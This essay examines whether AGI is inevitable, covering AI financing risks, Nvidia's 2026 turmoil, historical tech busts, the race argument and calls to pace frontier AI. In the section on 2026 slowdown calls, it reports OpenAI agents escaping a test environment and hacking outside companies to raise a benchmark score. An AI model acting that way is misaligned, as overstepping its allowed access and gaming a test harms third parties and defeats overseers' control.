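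Then Nvidia ran into trouble that had little to do with demand for AI. Its board accepted Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive on 11 November, after press reports about his personal relationships, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). Reuters reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into the company's accounting. In the week to 20 November, the Nasdaq index fell by about 10%, its worst week since March 2020. By then, Nvidia's shares had lost about 46% in seven weeks.

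Nvidia's customers had not stopped buying. The company forecast revenue of $130 billion for its next quarter, and investors sold the shares anyway.

On 23 November the board reinstated Huang, and Nvidia's shares rose 31.5%, according to Mint's *From Jensen Huang to Steve Jobs* (2026). The S&P 500, a broader index, recovered nearly half of the previous week's losses in a day, as NDTV's *Nvidia Live Updates* (2026) reported. A rise of 31.5% does not cancel a fall of 46%:

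0.54 × 1.315 ≈ 0.71

Nvidia's shares were therefore still about 29% below their early October level. The size of the rebound suggests that investors had been worried about Nvidia's leadership at least as much as about AI. Some of their other worries remain. California's attorney general is investigating whether Nvidia's chips or confidential information reached China, and S&P may lower Nvidia's credit rating, according to HotNews.ro's *Scenariu sumbru pentru IA*.

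Anthropic went public during the market's worst week in years. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70–78, and raised a record $81 billion. The shares later dipped below $83 but were about 45% above it in early December. Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately from Nvidia, Google, the chip designer AMD and others, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Several of these investors also sell chips or computing to AI companies, so this part of the money is circular too. The demand for Anthropic's shares shows that investors had not given up on AI, but they have become choosier. OpenAI recently had to reduce both the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it sought.

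### How a crash would slow AI

Suppose AI revenue disappoints in 2027. Investors expect lower profits, so share prices fall. If investors have been paying partly for the promise of AGI, a disappointing AI model could also lower share prices, even while sales were growing. Companies that sell shares to pay for data centres then raise less money per share, and after a 30% fall they have to issue 43% more shares to raise the same amount.

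Lenders also become nervous and charge more. Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years. A company that borrows $10 billion to buy chips and repays it in equal instalments over that time pays about $2.0 billion a year at 6% interest, and about $2.7 billion at 16%, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds in October. A project with a small profit margin could not survive that increase. Many borrowers would get no loan at all, because lenders can refuse.

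Banks can quickly become reluctant to lend. After the United States tightened its chip export rules in November, lenders wanted extra guarantees for a $6.6 billion loan to the Asian developer Bridge Data Centres, and one bank pulled out of a $372 million loan to another company. These banks were responding to legal risk, but a fall in expected revenue would also give them reason to hesitate.

Developers who cannot borrow cancel or postpone their data centres and order fewer chips. Nvidia then earns less and has less to invest in its customers, so more of them struggle to borrow. Anthropic told investors before its share sale that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing. If those suppliers lose that financing, the computing Anthropic has ordered could arrive late, cost more, or not arrive at all.

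Large data centres take years to build, so much of the shortfall in compute would appear a year or more after the crash. Total compute would probably keep growing, but more slowly. In the earlier example, the world starts with 100 units of AI compute and normally has 250 a year later. At that pace, companies would have installed about 20 units in the quarter before the start. If a crash halved quarterly installations and they stayed at that level, the total would reach 141 after one year and 182 after two, compared with 625 after two years on the old trend. If AI progress is proportional to the growth rate of compute, as in the model of time horizons, it would fall to a little over a third of its old pace in the first year and slow further in the second, which would be enough to make many forecasts of early AGI wrong.

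### Railways, fibre and the AI winters

Investors have often lost fortunes on technologies that went on to change the world. In the 1840s, British investors rushed to buy shares in new railway companies. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time. AI has had its own busts, known as AI winters, when funders lost patience with disappointing results.

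| Episode | Did investors lose? | Did building stop? | Did the technology stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway mania, 1840s | Yes. Shares fell by roughly two-thirds from their 1845 peak. | It slowed sharply after 1847, and companies abandoned about a third of the approved mileage. The network still roughly tripled between 1844 and 1850. | No |
| Telecom crash, 2001 | Yes. Large companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. | Mostly, for several years. Much of the cable already laid was sitting unused. | No. Internet traffic kept growing. |
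| AI winter of the 1970s | Few had invested. Governments had paid for most of the research. | Britain and the United States cut research funding. | No, but progress slowed. |
| AI winter of the late 1980s | Yes, especially in companies that made specialised AI computers. | The market for those computers collapsed. | No, but most work on the favoured methods of the time led nowhere. |

Railways and fibre already worked as their promoters said they would, but investors paid too much too early. The AI winters came because the technology itself fell short. Today's AI is closer to the railways in this respect, since customers already pay tens of billions of dollars for it. It could still fall short of AGI and leave investors who paid prices that assumed AGI with large losses.

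Foroohar adds that suppliers who lend to their customers make booms and busts bigger but rarely cause a full financial crisis. American railway companies lent farmers money to buy land along their lines, and some of those farmers later abandoned the land. The benefits of the railways took decades to arrive, but research suggests that without railways American farmland would have been worth over 60% less in 1890.

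AI investors may not have decades to wait for a return. Rails and fibre-optic cables can stay in use for a generation, but about 65% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending goes on servers and network equipment that it expects to last six years. The rest goes on data centres, with expected lives of 7 to 40 years. If building stopped for as long as it did after the telecom crash, companies would be left with buildings, power connections and ageing chips.

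None of these crashes made a technology disappear, which is good evidence that a crash would not end AI, but one could still delay it. The internet could keep growing after 2001 because telecom companies had built too much fibre, whereas AI companies today are short of compute.

### How long spending could keep growing

Even without a crash, spending on AI cannot keep growing at its present rate for long. The table starts with $730 billion, the midpoint of the four cloud companies' forecast for 2026, and increases it by 84% a year, the growth rate in the third quarter. World output is about $125 trillion, with assumed growth of 5% a year, including inflation.

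The last column gives the revenue that would let the companies pay for this spending without borrowing:

revenue needed = spending / (1 − share of revenue spent on running costs)

Running costs include electricity and staff. If they take half of revenue, the companies need $2 of revenue for every $1 they invest.

| Year | Spending | Share of world output | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% | $1.5 trillion |
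| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 1.0% | $2.7 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.5 trillion | 1.8% | $4.9 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.5 trillion | 3.1% | $9.1 trillion |
| 2030 | $8.4 trillion | 5.5% | $16.7 trillion |

Spending would reach 1% of world output in 2027 and pass 5% in 2030. The starting figure is rough because it includes Amazon's warehouses but leaves out Oracle, CoreWeave and every Chinese company. Spending would cross both thresholds in the same years if the calculation started instead from JPMorgan's estimate of $900 billion for AI infrastructure worldwide.

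The companies could probably afford 1%. They would need $2.7 trillion of revenue, about 20 times the current combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But profits from search, shopping and office software could cover part of the cost, and loans could cover more.

Those profits would hardly matter at the 2030 level. Revenue of $16.7 trillion would be about 11% of world output and, since workers earn roughly half of that output, more than a fifth of what the world earns from work. Customers would pay that much only if AI did a large share of the world's work, which would take something close to AGI. So either AI becomes that useful by about 2030 or spending growth slows before then.

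Financial analysts expect the growth in spending to slow. Globes cites an estimate, quoted by the European Central Bank, that the big American technology companies will invest a total of $5.5 trillion by 2030. The spending in the table adds up to more than three times that. Fitzgerald thinks the four cloud companies will probably spend about $1 trillion in 2027, 37% more than the year before. If spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach 1% of world output in 2028 and 5% in about 2034.

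### What would survive a crash

People who doubt that the money will run out can point to Anthropic, whose annualised revenue grew ninefold in ten months. No railway or telecom company grew that fast. If several AI companies managed a fraction of that growth for two more years, today's debts would look small next to their revenue.

The growth may already be slowing. Anthropic added $10 billion in October, a 14% increase, compared with an average of about 25% a month since the end of 2025. Even 14% a month would mean almost fivefold growth in a year. OpenAI's two flat months are more worrying, although they followed a strong quarter. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that a poorly received model was largely to blame. Both labs also face cheaper competitors. In a Capgemini survey, 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models, which anyone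 can download and run.

A sudden crash would not use up the leading labs' cash either. Anthropic received about $79 billion, before fees, from its public share sale, in which existing shareholders sold a small part of the shares. It also raised $26 billion privately. WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* reports that the company has to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure over the next 12 months, which is less than it raised. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. At the average rate implied by its own projections, that would last a little over two years.

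Chips would also outlast the companies that bought them. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, its creditors would want to rent out or sell its computers, probably at a much lower price. Minevich expects many data centres to be struggling and half-used between 2028 and 2031. A lab with cash could take them over and keep increasing its own compute for a while, even if the world's total hardly grew. Microsoft and Anthropic would be well placed to do this. OpenAI would find it harder, because it has promised to spend 15 times its annualised revenue on computing and is still losing money.

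## Whether companies and governments could choose to slow down

Shortages of power, chips or money could delay AGI without anyone deciding to slow down. Those who call AGI inevitable claim that it will arrive even if people decide against it. Their usual reason is that companies and countries are in a race that none of them can leave.

### The race argument

Those who argue that AI development cannot be slowed say that if one developer holds back, another will build AGI anyway, so restraint changes only who builds it. They also say that developers cannot all agree to stop, because none could check that the others had.

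Amodei used part of this argument in a January essay. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read the essay as a commitment to racing because others would go ahead regardless. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, made the same point about China in September, saying "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

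Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts disputes the first premise in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), arguing that economic incentives are weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. The comparison is weak because AI, unlike penicillin, is not neglected. A better objection is that very few organisations can build a leading model today, since it takes a huge number of chips that nearly all come from one manufacturer, though more organisations will be able to as training gets cheaper.

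The second premise is partly right. Suppose American developers are a year ahead and halve their pace, while Chinese developers carry on as before. After two years, the Americans have made one year's progress and the Chinese have caught up. The Americans have delayed AGI by a year, but slowing down further would not delay it any more, because the Chinese developers would get there first. Leaders acting alone can delay AGI by about as much as their lead. Trump puts the American lead at a year to a year and a half, but some Chinese models seem to be only months behind.

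The delay could be longer if the followers depend on the leaders. *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation. A developer that learns from another's models will find it harder to keep improving at the same pace when those models stop improving.

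Verification is the hardest part. Large data centres are easy to find, and Epoch AI tracks them from outside, but it is hard to know what their chips are doing. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that a nuclear power plant can be recognised early in its construction, while a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors inside the building could tell the difference. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, as some banking supervisors do. That could work between American companies, but an agreement between China and the United States would require each to let foreign inspectors into some of its most sensitive sites.

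### When it pays to race

The race argument also assumes that each side would rather build AGI whatever the other does. Grace tests this with a simple game. Two players, Alice and Bob, each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anybody builds, there is some chance of a disaster that costs both players ten units. These are Alice's average results:

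| Chance of disaster | Neither builds | Only Alice builds | Only Bob builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

If building AGI carries no risk of disaster, Alice does better by building it whether or not Bob does, as in an ordinary arms race. If disaster is certain, she should never build it. If the risk is 50%, she should do what Bob does, so an agreement not to build would hold as long as each trusted the other to keep it.

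With these payoffs, Alice should always build if the risk is below 45%. Grace cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%, which would make AI development an arms race. But Grace made up the payoffs, and a loss of ten units is small for extinction. If the disaster cost 100 units, the threshold would fall to about 8%.

Whether two governments are in an arms race depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Trump talks as if the top row of the table applied. "You're going to have a winner and a loser," he said in September, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If he came to think the risk was large, he would have a selfish reason to stop.

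### Technologies that people held back

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* studies cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others.

People most often cite human cloning as an example of restraint. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued cloning or genetic modification of people, even without an explicit agreement, and that China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. However, a cloned child takes about twenty years to grow up and gives no government an advantage over its rivals, whereas a better AI model can earn money or find flaws in an enemy's software within weeks.

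Supersonic airliners are a weaker case. The US Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and in 1973 regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The British and French Concorde flew passengers from 1976 until 2003, and nothing has replaced it. But Concorde burned a great deal of fuel and few airlines wanted it, so cost explains much of what people credit to restraint. AI does not face the same lack of demand.

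Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that enemies can limit a technology that makes them more powerful. Only nine countries have them, though many more could build them, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Washington and Moscow negotiated many of these cuts, and let inspectors verify them, while aiming missiles at each other. Both already had the weapon they were limiting, though, whereas preventing AGI would mean acting before anyone has it. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that this is an advantage, because it is much easier to regulate innovation than to stop a finished technology from spreading. But AI training needs chips that businesses everywhere want, while a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few businesses use.

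Nuclear power shows how restraint can reinforce itself. Safety rules raised the cost of building American plants about tenfold, according to AI Impacts. Companies then built fewer plants, so they learned less about building them cheaply. AI companies could avoid this loss of learning by improving models for their own research without selling them. The risks also differ, because building half as many power plants roughly halves the risk, whereas a single AI system might be enough to cause a global disaster.

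The largest sums are in geoengineering by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No large country does it, because opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented the research that might show whether it is safe. The taboo on this research was strong but depended on very few people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI research is far too large and well paid for such a taboo to take hold easily.

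AI Impacts' more general doubt about its own cases is that the people who held back might not have gained much by going ahead. During the Covid pandemic, researchers could have tested vaccines sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers. This might have saved many thousands of lives, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much of what AGI would be worth.

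Drug testing is some evidence that governments can slow companies down. Drug companies would earn money sooner if they could skip clinical trials, yet they spend billions of dollars a year on them because regulators require them. AI Impacts thinks this works partly because people blame regulators for approving something harmful but seldom for refusing something good. An AI regulator might be just as cautious. But a company can use an AI model to help build the next one before anyone outside the company has seen it, whereas a drug company earns nothing from a drug until it is approved.

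### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Willison (2026) later put the number of signatures at 1,324, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI backed the effort and said that the world would need to pace AI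 "at some point in the future", which is much easier to promise than slowing down now.

In September, Amodei went further, calling for companies to let in outside evaluators, then for democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and then for a global agreement that included China. He thought a pause had made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Altman agreed and said that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Musk replied in three words, and Outlook India notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Axios, in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), also lists Hassabis among the supporters.

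In November, Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The outline includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block dangerous training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If a company needed four such steps to reach AGI, the waits would add 8 to 12 months, or less if it used the time for other work. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

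*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the outline had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The US government had already chosen a milder course. On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and board oversight. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. Jensen Huang, who had dismissed talk of the singularity, could sign it alongside Amodei probably because it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

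On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) says the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings. A victory would bind only those five companies. But the case is a reason to doubt that such warnings are just good marketing, since plaintiffs can now use them as evidence.

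### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI has stopped work several times, which is better evidence that companies can slow down than any statement. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests.

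So a leading company can stop, even during a race and while its revenue is flat. But these pauses were short. At the pace METR measured in January, when time horizons were doubling about every 131 days, an 11-day pause amounts to less than a tenth of a doubling. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, only weeks after OpenAI had planned to release the model it shelved. No company has yet held back long enough for a rival to get clearly ahead, which is the situation the race argument is about.

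### Where China stands

China has discussed AI risk with the United States. During a visit to Washington in September, President Xi Jinping said that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He and Trump agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on what Trump prefers to call super intelligence. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would cover methods for testing AI. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which also notes that the United States had tightened its chip export controls just before the meeting. Sharing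 tests and warnings could build some trust, but it doesn't slow AI development in either country.

China's government rejected Amodei's version of a slowdown. In his September essay, Amodei called for cooperation with China but also asked Washington to deny it powerful chips and chipmaking equipment (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times said the essay was full of provisions to contain China. Their objection is easy to understand, since agreeing to slow down on those terms would mean agreeing to stay behind.

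In 2024 the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* in Seoul, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so the promise is hard to test in either China or the United States.

Grace argued in 2022 that if the United States wanted to slow down and only fear of China prevented it, China could propose that both slow down and the Americans would accept. Trump's answer in September suggests that they would not. He said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" because it is ahead and intends to stay ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Another president could choose a different policy.

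### Whether the companies want rules that suit them

Since October 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in August he called a plan for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. In September he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves. His post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), says they are the frontier and should stop pretending that they need a regulator's approval or an antitrust exemption.

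The challenge is fair, and OpenAI's pauses show that a company can do some of what he asks. But neither company can slow down for long without losing its place to the other. They would have to agree on a pace, and an agreement between the two market leaders to limit their own products could well break antitrust law. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

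Critics on the left share the suspicion but want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Amodei's own wording helps this argument, because he promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and the leading company has the most advantage to protect.

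The details of the proposals are more informative than the motives. In June OpenAI published a framework for regulating companies like itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that it specified preemption, or federal law overriding state law, far more fully than the methods for measuring risk. A company trying to capture its regulator would write something like that. Amodei's November outline looks less like an attempt at regulatory capture. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei opposes broad preemption and presents the five principles as a minimum. A law that let the government block Anthropic's own training runs could seriously hurt Anthropic. It might still hurt smaller rivals more, since a team of resident evaluators would be a serious expense for a start-up but a trivial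 one for a company with $81 billion of annualised revenue.

Whoever is right about the motives, the accusation assumes that regulation can slow AI developers down, because otherwise it could not protect anyone's lead. Sacks also says that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for the two companies to agree not to build it, which suggests that he does not consider it inevitable.

### Delay and permanent prevention

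A handful of companies could delay AGI by a year or two if they cooperated, as could a single law in the country where most of the chips are. Preventing it permanently would require every capable government to cooperate for as long as anyone knew how to build it.

Enforcing a ban would also get harder with time. Suppose reaching AGI took 100,000 of today's chips, and inspectors could reliably find any group of chips that large. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the same training run would need about 11,000 chips after two years and 1,200 after four. Many universities and companies could then afford it, and inspectors would have to search far more places. A ban on large training runs would probably slow these efficiency gains, which depend partly on large experiments, but people could still think of better algorithms. A lasting ban would therefore also have to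 cover some research and the sale of chips, and governments would have to keep tightening it.

Grace warns against concluding that a delay is worthless because it can't last forever. Many of the restraints AI Impacts studied have lasted for decades, far longer than the gap between the companies' forecasts and the experts'. The American ban on supersonic flight over land stood for 52 years before Trump ordered regulators to lift it in 2025. A ban on AGI that began in 2027 and lasted as long would run until 2079. Calling AGI inevitable because a later government would lift the ban would be a prediction about what people will choose.
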